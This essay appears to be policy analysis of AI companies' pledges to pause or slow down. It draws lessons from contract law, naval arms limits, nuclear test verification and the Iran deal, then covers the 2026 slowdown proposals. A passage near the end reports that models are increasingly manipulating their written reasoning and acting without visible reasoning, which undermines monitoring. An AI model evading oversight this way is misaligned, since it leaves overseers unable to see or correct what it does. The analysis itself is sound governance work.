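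OpenAI and Anthropic are in a position like Glaxo's, since OpenAI could escape its promise by declaring AGI, and Anthropic by redefining a "highly capable" model or not looking closely at its rivals. Neither company has promised not to act for the purpose of avoiding its trigger. Such a promise would restrict them little if they are sincere, and the J&J case shows that judges can enforce one without punishing honest failure. Will found J&J's work on a different robot flawed in hindsight but reasonable, and she awarded nothing for breach of contract over that robot.

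The comparison with Velys also made J&J's conduct much easier to judge, because nobody had to define a proper effort in the abstract. Anthropic could similarly promise to investigate its rivals' progress as thoroughly as it does when planning its own products. But making such a comparison requires evidence. The two sides in the J&J case produced over 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before trial, and the finance chief's remark would never have come out if nobody had been able to demand internal records.

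Even very broad discretion in a contract has limits. The justices cited a case in which an underwriter could cancel a sale in its "absolute judgment", but the court held that it had to use that judgment honestly and in good faith. Anthropic would have the same duty when deciding whether its lead is significant if it had made its promise in a contract governed by Delaware law.

### A party able to sue, and a loss that money can repair

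The main limit of these comparisons is that each contract had a counterparty with the right to sue or collect, whose potential loss was financial. Auris's former shareholders had $2.35 billion at stake, which gave them reason to spend years in court. Money could also compensate them fairly well, because the contract set a payment for every milestone.

Will's method of calculating damages does not work for a promise to stand down. If OpenAI wrongly refused to assist a rival, a court might estimate what the rival lost without its help. But most of the harm from an unsafe race would fall on people who were not party to the promise, and if the race went badly enough, damages awarded years later would be of little use to them.

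Courts can order people to act as well as to pay, and Delaware judges have made reluctant buyers complete mergers. A judge could therefore order a company to pause if someone with the right to sue asked early enough. A rival would have a strong motive to sue because it would gain commercially from Anthropic's delay. But to prove that Anthropic was far ahead, the rival would have to show the court how weak its own unreleased models were, which it would hardly want its customers and investors to know.

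Investors in pandemic bonds received high interest for accepting the risk of losing their money. An AI company that commits to standing down gets no such payment, so it has less reason to accept a strict trigger.

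## Arms control limits tied to what a rival can do

Governments that limit their weapons by treaty seldom have a court to settle whether a trigger has been met, and no payment would make up for losing a war. Each has to judge for itself what its rivals can do, usually from poor evidence. AI developers that promise to stand down are in much the same position. In 1938 the naval powers had to act on a trigger that depended on battleships they had never seen. After 1974 the United States had to check Soviet compliance with an exact limit on nuclear tests, though it could measure the tests only roughly. In 2015 the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal tried to express in months how close Iran was to a bomb.

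### Battleships nobody had seen

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons. Japan, the other great naval power of the Pacific, refused to join. If Japan built larger battleships, the limit could leave the three with weaker ships, so they wrote escape clauses into the treaty (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

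One was a formula trigger. Battleship guns could be no wider than 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to a 1922 naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Japan, which had signed the 1922 treaty, did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to find out what guns Japan was making.

The escalation clause, Article 25, was much harder to apply. If a country outside the treaty "authorised, constructed or acquired" a ship over the limits, each party could exceed them as far as it thought its national security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, consult them, and wait three months. Unlike the size of the response, the trigger was a question of fact about another country's shipbuilding, and no one was responsible for answering it.

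In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships "of considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", according to NavWeaps's summary of American intelligence on the ships. On February 5 the three governments sent notes to Tokyo. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that they would "resume their liberty of action" unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded (Hansard, 1938). Japan declined a week later, arguing that exchanging information would do little for disarmament without a limit on the total size of each navy.

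The Americans then decided to invoke the clause. But in a telegram of March 8, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection", because there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had authorized or built an oversized ship. He relied instead on Japan's refusal to answer, which he said affected American security.

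Hull's argument better fits another clause of the treaty, Article 26, which covered any change of circumstances that a government believed affected its security. But Article 26 only let a government alter its building program for the year, and Hull wanted bigger ships. He therefore used the clause that allowed bigger ships, but gave the kind of reason Article 26 called for.

His inference was still sensible. A government building ordinary battleships could easily have said so and kept three rivals bound by the limit. Japan might also have refused to say just to keep its rivals guessing, so its silence was good evidence but not proof.

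The parties had promised to try to keep any departure small, and they spent the next three months arguing over its size. Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported in April that the British thought any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*). Hull answered in May that the United States would accept 45,000 tons or no limit (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). On June 30 the three governments signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons. Hansard records that Britain had wanted a lower limit and announced that it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being.

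The suspicion was right, but every estimate of the ships' size was too low. Warships Research's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) gives the true figures for Yamato, the first of them.

| Estimate | Size | Main guns |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and German attachés, about January 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16-inch |
| American attaché, November 1941 | 40,000 tons | Nine 16-inch |
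| US Office of Naval Intelligence, October 1942 | 35,000 tons | Nine 16-inch |
| US Office of Naval Intelligence, August 1944 | 40,000 tons | Smaller than 18-inch |
| Actual ship | 62,315 tons | Nine 18.1-inch |

Yamato exceeded the old limit by 78%, while the new limit was 29% higher than the old one. The later American estimates were worse than the early ones, partly because Japan called the 18.1-inch gun a "special type 40 cm", which is about 16 inches. Expectations about what was practical also distorted the estimates. In February 1944, ship designers studying an aerial photograph concluded that the ship must displace at least 60,000 tons, then argued that such a ship would be impractical.

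A false alarm about a rival can start the arms race it warned of. American officials in 1938 worried even more about a class of fast, heavily armed Japanese cruisers than about the battleships, according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. Japan never built such ships. Similar reports later led the United States to order six large cruisers, and Japan responded by ordering six of its own.

The closest AI equivalent of Article 25 is the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival develops a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI has promised to "rigorously confirm" this before doing so. In 1938, three governments with embassies in Tokyo could not confirm what they suspected, but they invoked Article 25 anyway because they thought waiting was too dangerous. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to do the same. Article 25 at least required three months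 of talks and led to a new limit, whereas OpenAI's clause does not require it to consult other developers.

Anthropic could not easily treat silence as the naval powers did. If it assumed that a silent rival was close behind, it would almost never have to delay, because companies rarely describe their unreleased models. If it instead assumed that the rival was far behind, the rival could hold Anthropic back by saying nothing.

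### A line at 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, a negotiator's account, explains that the delegations left the two countries' leaders to set the figure at a meeting. The negotiator had expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The limit was a single number whose meaning neither side could dispute, but they still argued over whether either had exceeded it.

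American experts estimated the yield, or explosive force, of a Soviet test from its seismic waves. An explosion shakes the ground, and instruments thousands of kilometers away record how strongly. After correcting for distance and conditions at the recording station, seismologists get a magnitude m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield Y:

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

They find a and b from explosions of known yield, then use the formula to estimate unknown yields from magnitude. The slope b is usually around 0.75, so overestimating the magnitude by only 0.23 doubles the estimated yield.

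The United States had based its formula for estimating the size of an explosion from seismic waves mainly on tests in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains why the formula did not transfer to the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore looks much bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

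Correcting for this became a political fight. In 1977 the Carter administration began to allow for the difference, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that tests which had looked like 300 kilotons, twice the limit, now counted as legal, and saw the change as a way to avoid a confrontation. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that ignoring the geology had led to false accusations of cheating. Theirs was the better argument, because the difference between the sites is real. But people who already distrust a rival will understandably be suspicious of a correction that reclassifies its apparent violations as compliance.

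The Reagan administration told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the limit. When experts measured American tests in the same way, about as many came out above it, and all the estimates were within the range expected if neither country had cheated. The largest Soviet tests up to 1982 also had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, which suggests that the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit but not beyond it.

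### Where to put the alarm

The usual estimate of the error was a "factor of two", meaning that the true yield was between half and double the reading 95% of the time. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the reading has a standard deviation of

σ = ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.354

Suppose the Soviet Union sets off a permitted 120-kiloton bomb. The reading exceeds 150 kilotons if the error is more than ln(150/120) / 0.354, or about 0.63 standard deviations, which happens 26% of the time. Treating every reading above 150 kilotons as a violation would therefore lead to a false accusation after about one in four such tests.

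The United States could reduce these false alarms by objecting only to higher readings, but it would then miss more real violations.

| Object to readings above | False alarm, 120-kiloton test | False alarm, 150-kiloton test | Missed violation, 200-kiloton test | Missed violation, 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 26% | 50% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 7% | 21% | 50% | 13% |
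| 250 kilotons | 2% | 7% | 74% | 30% |
| 300 kilotons | 0.5% | 2.5% | 87% | 50% |

None of the rows is a good option. Setting the alarm at 200 kilotons still leads to a false accusation in about one of every five tests that a compliant country conducts at the limit, and it misses half of all 200-kiloton violations. The best row depends on how much harm an extra 50 kilotons does compared with a false accusation, which seismology cannot measure.

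Better measurement improves the results in every row of the table. With an error factor of 1.3 instead of 2, an alarm set at 200 kilotons would wrongly flag a 150-kiloton test 1.6% of the time and miss a 300-kiloton test about once in 800 times.

Even the cruder measurement deterred cheating better than its critics suggested. The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, since fewer than one in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would be measured at 150 or less. The chance of two such tests both being measured that low is about one in 1,600. A country that cheats cannot know beforehand whether the error will hide a violation, and each further violation makes exposure more likely.

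Repeated tests can also make a compliant country appear to break the limit. If a country tests 20 bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, the chance that at least one is measured at 225 kilotons or more is over 90%. The two governments had partly foreseen honest mistakes and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for talks about them. A promise to stand down could include a similar rule, under which a measurement slightly over the threshold would lead to an inquiry before the promise takes effect.

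This reasoning works only for random error. A bias, such as the one from using Nevada's formula in Kazakhstan, pushes every reading in the same direction and doesn't average out. AI capability scores have both kinds of error. If a company tests its own model with better software than it uses for a rival's, repeating the tests won't remove the advantage.

### Measuring at the test site

To remove the bias, the two governments had to measure explosions at the test sites. The American method, CORRTEX, ran an electrical cable down a hole drilled beside the one holding the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. The speed of the shock wave and the properties of the nearby rock gave the yield, so the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer no longer mattered. But foreigners had to bring their equipment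 to the site of a secret weapons test.

Until then, the Senate had refused to ratify the treaty, partly because nobody could measure Soviet tests well enough. Ratification might have improved the measurements, because the two sides would then have exchanged geological data and the yields of calibration tests. But many experts doubted the value of the reported yields, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check them.

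The standard for adequate measurement also changed. In 1974 American officials accepted an error factor of two. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people suspected they had chosen that figure because CORRTEX could achieve it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could come close to that accuracy if each side calibrated the other's test site with a few explosions of known yield.

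In August and September 1988, each country sent a team to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the treaty's ratification on December 11, 1990 to the success of these experiments. Each side could now measure the other's larger tests on site, but the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test that October.

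The two governments took sixteen years to agree on how to measure a quantity that physicists had defined exactly from the start. AI companies would first have to agree on what to measure, and they have much less time. The joint experiments are still a useful model. Two developers could let one evaluator run the same tests on a model from each, only to calibrate the method, before either had to accept a trigger based on it.

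### Distance to a bomb, in months

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the best precedent for measuring how close a rival is to building something. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's "breakout time" to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb using all its known equipment and material.

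Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope U-235, and a weapon needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers count their output in separative work units (SWU). The Washington Institute puts the work required for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU and the yearly output of an IR-1, Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, at 0.75 to 1 SWU. Leaving out practical delays, breakout time in months is roughly

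12 × (W − S) / (N × e)

where W is the work needed for one bomb, S the work already done on the uranium in stock, N the number of centrifuges and e the yearly output of each.

Before the deal, Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s. At 1 SWU a year each and starting from natural uranium, they would have needed 12 × 5,000 / 9,000, or 6.7 months. Using another 9,000 that stood idle would have cut the time to 3.3 months, even without the enriched uranium Iran already had. *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Arms Control Association, 2021) gives two to three months for the same period and the Washington Institute gives six to seven, largely because they agreed on the physics but made different assumptions about which centrifuges and uranium Iran would use.

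The deal limited each input. Iran could use only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to enrich uranium, enrich it to no more than 3.67%, and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The stockpile matters because enriched uranium is "stored enrichment work", as the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser put it (quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock*, 2015). By the time uranium reaches 20%, about nine-tenths of the work needed to make weapons-grade material is done.

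By a standard enrichment calculation, 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5% stores roughly 800 SWU. The formula then gives

12 × (5,000 − 800) / (5,060 × 0.83) ≈ 12 months

for an output of 0.83 SWU per machine. At 1 SWU the answer is 10 months, and at 0.75 it is just over 13. This is an uncertainty of a few months in a figure of about a year, and inspectors could narrow it by watching how the machines performed. The inputs could also be traded against each other. Negotiators could allow more centrifuges, for example, in return for a smaller stockpile.

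The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* warns that breakout estimates often assume the worst case. They also cover only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a weapon. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a working weapon, and how long that took would have depended partly on its past weapons research. The Foreign Policy Research Institute complained that American negotiators were unwilling to make Iran disclose that research in full.

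### Checking the inputs and restoring the sanctions

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted centrifuges, weighed uranium and sampled how enriched it was, but never had to measure breakout time itself. Under the Iran nuclear deal, they could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz daily, and instruments there monitored the enrichment level continuously. Stored centrifuges were kept under cameras and seals. The IAEA also tracked uranium from the mine onward and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so that Iran could not easily supply a secret plant.

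Those checks depended on Iran's cooperation. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Iran restricted inspections in 2021 and removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. The agency could still measure the declared stockpile but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, so one of the inputs had to be guessed.

The deal's trigger was a judgement that Iran had shown "significant non-performance" of its commitments. A fall in breakout time below a year did not require anyone to act. Any one participant could invoke the trigger by notifying the United Nations Security Council, and the council's old sanctions would then return automatically unless it passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under this procedure, called snapback, a veto could only help restore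 the old ones by blocking the resolution to keep them suspended.

In August 2020, the United States made the first attempt to use snapback, the Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The attempt failed over whether the United States still counted as a participant. It had left the deal two years earlier, and 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected its right to use snapback.

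Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notice on August 28, 2025. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. On September 19 a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of September 27. Iran, Russia and China still called the move legally void.

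The Europeans also acted very late. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's breakout time had already fallen to between three and four months by December 2020, nearly five years earlier. Good inspections showed them what was happening, but they held off because they hoped to revive the deal by negotiation, and snapback would have ended that hope. They probably acted when they did more because their right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025 than because of any new measurement of Iran's program.

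Snapback is still the part of the deal that a stand-down agreement could copy most easily. Suppose five developers have agreed that a leader must pause if one of them files a complaint backed by an evaluator's findings. If the pause needs a majority vote to begin, the leader can block it by persuading two others to vote with it. If the pause begins after 30 days unless a majority votes to stop it, the leader's allies have to defend the leader openly, and delay works against them. Rivals might complain just to slow the leader down, so the evaluator's findings would have to be part of the trigger.

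### What the formula for AGI would need

Each input to breakout time has a rough AI equivalent.

| Input for a bomb | Nearest equivalent for AGI | How well outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | AI chips | Fairly well, from sales and power use |
| Output per centrifuge | Progress per unit of computing power, which depends on algorithms | Poorly, because companies keep their methods secret |
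| Enriched uranium in stock | Trained models that a company can improve further | Only for released models |
| Work needed for one bomb | Total work needed to reach AGI | Nobody knows, including the companies |

The problem in the last row is the most serious. The 5,000 SWU figure comes from well-understood physics and a fixed definition of how much uranium a bomb needs. AGI has no agreed definition, and no experiment or theory shows how much computing power would produce it. A country also gets steadily closer to a bomb as its centrifuges run, but a company can spend ten times as much on a training run and find that its model still lacks judgment.

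An outsider could guess, but the error would be very large. In the example in Anthropic's scaling policy, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold a year. Suppose experts agree on everything except how much more training AGI requires, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Their predicted dates for AGI would then differ by log 100 / log 9, or about 2.1 years, longer than the two-year period in OpenAI's sample trigger. A 10,000-fold disagreement would spread the dates over more than four years.

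The other inputs also change too quickly. An IR-1's output stayed at about 1 SWU a year, and the deal restricted better machines because they would have shortened breakout time. AI companies constantly improve their algorithms, and nobody has proposed a reliable way to count ideas that researchers haven't written down. If models speed up research on their successors, the rate of progress will depend on how close a company already is to AGI. An estimate of breakout time that includes this feedback could fall from two years to six months without anyone buying another chip.

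Developers could still cap the inputs that outsiders can count, as the Iran negotiators did. Inspectors could check a limit on chips or on the size of training runs. But the Iran negotiators could calculate that limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium would leave about a year to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. Without a similar formula, AI companies would not know whether their cap left them a year or a few weeks.

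## The 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown

OpenAI promised to yield if a rival was close to AGI first, and Anthropic promised to wait if it was well ahead itself. In 2026 people at both companies began to argue for a different arrangement, in which all the leading developers would slow down at the same threshold. They would not have to work out who was ahead, and they would keep their relative positions, but each company would have to believe that the others had slowed too. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company that expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", a trigger based on what rivals do rather than how good their models are.

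*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) described an earlier form of the idea. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some research and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They resume once they understand the ability and have adequate safeguards. This is a danger threshold, except that one company's test result binds every developer. The paper described four ways to run the scheme: public pressure, a contract between developers, one auditor hired by all of them, or a law. The 2026 proposals draw on all four, but most leave out the test.

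### What each proposal would require

Employees acted first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 people at frontier companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

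Three essays followed within a week in September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI's policy was to support mandatory national rules, with voluntary industry standards until those rules exist. Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

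On November 30 both companies went further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Amodei's second essay proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic would do in the meantime.

| Proposal | Trigger | Action | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | None | Build the tools for a slowdown | Not specified |
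| Pachocki, September 6 | Too little confidence in alignment and monitoring | Slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards exist | Each company now; later auditors, government agencies or international bodies |
| Lehane, September 9 | Failure to meet safety standards not yet written | Slow or stop development | Governments, with voluntary industry standards first |
| Amodei, about September 12 | Limits on the rate of progress, not yet set | Take adequate time to make models safe | Each company, with evaluators to confirm it |
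| OpenAI, November 30 | A series of capability thresholds, not yet set | Prove that safeguards are adequate before passing each one | Not specified |
| Amodei, November 30 | A new frontier model | Wait before using it to improve the next one | Anthropic for its own wait; the law for everyone's |

Only Anthropic's waiting period has a definite trigger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company can apply this rule by counting days, without making forecasts or knowing about its rivals. The rule must define "new", however, because a company could otherwise describe each model as an update of the last one.

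The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and cannot start on the next without the newest one's help. A 14-day wait would cut its output from about 4.1 generations a year to 3.5, and a 90-day wait would cut it to two. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, and a 14-day wait might then barely slow the company. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is probably the larger sacrifice. Parekh writes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long delay.

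Almost in passing, Amodei also made a promise to stand down that doesn't depend on rivals. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". However, the trigger is the company's own belief, and nobody outside can tell what evidence would change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

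### OpenAI's moving limit

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits they want could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

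One suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". It is a strange choice for a limit defined relative to people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and McLean, 2022) found that people were consistently worse at predicting text than even a small version of GPT-3. If perplexity measured intelligence in the ordinary sense, AI would have overtaken people by 2020. Perplexity can still rank models tested on the same text, but it has no useful human level from which to measure how far ahead or behind a model is.

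A limit on perplexity would also encourage companies to improve their models in ways the limit doesn't cover. A developer that had reached the limit could stop improving its pretraining and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead.

OpenAI's other criterion is more promising. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. To monitor its models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning they write before they answer. Pachocki disclosed in September that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing any reasoning. He thought researchers might be able to reverse the trend. If they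 can't, the first threshold may be close. OpenAI has not explained how far its ability to monitor models would have to decline to reach that threshold.

### Who agreed, and who objected

Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, describes the call as global and gaining traction. Altman already leaned that way. A September report by Curi and colleagues was headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and Constantin notes that Altman asked the UN Security Council that month for shared standards on frontier AI. But Amodei's plan was easy to endorse because it sets no threshold for slowing down.

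The American government was less keen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that China would not pause. On September 29 President Trump hosted the heads of the big technology companies at the White House for an "Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

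Bessent's objection is serious because a slowdown among American companies, like Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads, can last only as long as the gap to the nearest developer outside it. On Epoch AI's index in September, the Chinese company Moonshot was 4.4 months behind Anthropic. If the American companies kept a two-month lead, they could delay by about 2.4 months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which would require China to join or export controls on chips to widen the gap. He argues for both. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that a slowdown "works only if it is done internationally".

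A short slowdown could still have some value if China refused to join. Two months could be enough to repair a known fault in monitoring or containment, and Bessent's argument does not count against a slowdown if the United States can safely give up that much of its lead.

Critics of the companies made nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies had not slowed at all. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay. Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI answered with GPT-6.2 Astra. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while it called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Trent calls the slowdown a "moat", since whoever leads today still leads when a joint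 slowdown ends.

Amodei's answer was in the first essay, where he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would "still seem fast". He wants companies to take enough time over safety, and outsiders to confirm that they have. This is consistent, but no pattern of releases could contradict it, because he named no rate that would be too fast. OpenAI could point to its September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". By the end of November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which somewhat weakened the complaint.

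Trent's point about the moat also explains why it is easier to persuade a leading company to agree to a joint slowdown than to promise to yield. Trailing companies are the ones that might refuse, or sign and then secretly try to catch up.

By early December the companies had a voluntary accord and several public statements of support, but no common position. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord called for the rest of the industry to take similar steps. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

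### How companies could check one another

A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals' models have crossed the agreed line and whether those rivals have stopped the work they promised to stop. The companies have already built some of the means to find out.

| Method | What it could reveal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company follows its own rules, including in training | Begun at Anthropic; advocated in the White House accord |
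| Government tests before release | Dangerous abilities in finished models | In use, voluntary |
| Reports of large training runs | That a run has passed a size limit | Required in the European Union |
| Protected whistleblowers | Hidden breaches | Partial protection in California |
| Cryptographic comparison | Who is ahead, without the scores | Proposed |

Embedded evaluators would see the most. Amodei wants each company to give an outside team much the same access as employees, covering training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties based on what they find. An evaluator who works by invitation can at most publish a finding, and might then lose access. Still, an evaluator's report would be very useful to a rival deciding whether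 to keep its side of an agreement, because the rival needs only the information.

The government's tests come at a later stage. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports agreements in May that let officials evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June Trump ordered a wider framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not say whether they would publish it. Tests before release don't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, and a slowdown of automated AI research mostly concerns those models.

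Reports of training runs would reveal such models if the reporting limit is low enough. President Biden's order required American developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to the December article by 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that led the field, with less than that, so the American rule would have missed them. The European Union's limit is ten times lower, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the limit or knowing that it will. The Commission does not pass those reports to rivals.

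Whistleblowers are the best defense against a secret project. Hundreds of people may work on a large training run, and keeping all of them quiet is difficult. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. It might not protect someone who reported that a company had broken a private agreement with its rivals, particularly if the work that broke the agreement looked harmless. Companies could close this gap by promising in the agreement not to punish anyone who reported a breach.

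### Comparing scores without revealing them

Anthropic's promise raises the narrower problem of how to tell whether it has a significant lead while its rivals keep their scores secret. Cryptographers have studied this kind of problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing their wealth.

In Yao's solution, known as a garbled circuit, the two companies first agree on a question, such as "Is A's score at least 3.5 points above B's?", and write it as a circuit of simple logical steps. Company A scrambles the circuit by replacing every 0 and 1 with a random key, then sends it to company B with the keys for A's score. B gets the keys for its own score through an exchange that hides from A which keys B took. B can then run the scrambled circuit, which gives a yes or no answer and reveals nothing else about either score.

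The mathematics is sound, but it keeps the scores secret without ensuring that they are accurate. A company that wanted to avoid a delay could enter a low number. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to test each model and digitally sign the result, and the circuit would have to check the signature. But an evaluator trusted to test both models could compare the results itself and announce the answer. Cryptography therefore adds little unless the companies insist on different evaluators, as American and Chinese developers probably would.

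Repeated questions can also reveal the size of the gap. If the gap is between 0 and 10 points, each answer can halve the range, so ten questions would narrow it to about a hundredth of a point. An agreement would have to fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone could ask it.

### When knowing the gap makes things worse

All of this assumes that it's good for rivals to know how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which this knowledge can be harmful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

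Take two teams that regard a rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe. If both capabilities are public, the team behind has nothing to lose and will drop its safety to zero for a chance of winning. The leader can then afford only as much safety as its lead:

s = c₁ − c₂

A team that is 0.6 ahead builds an AI that is 60% safe, while a team that is level with its rival builds one with no safety.

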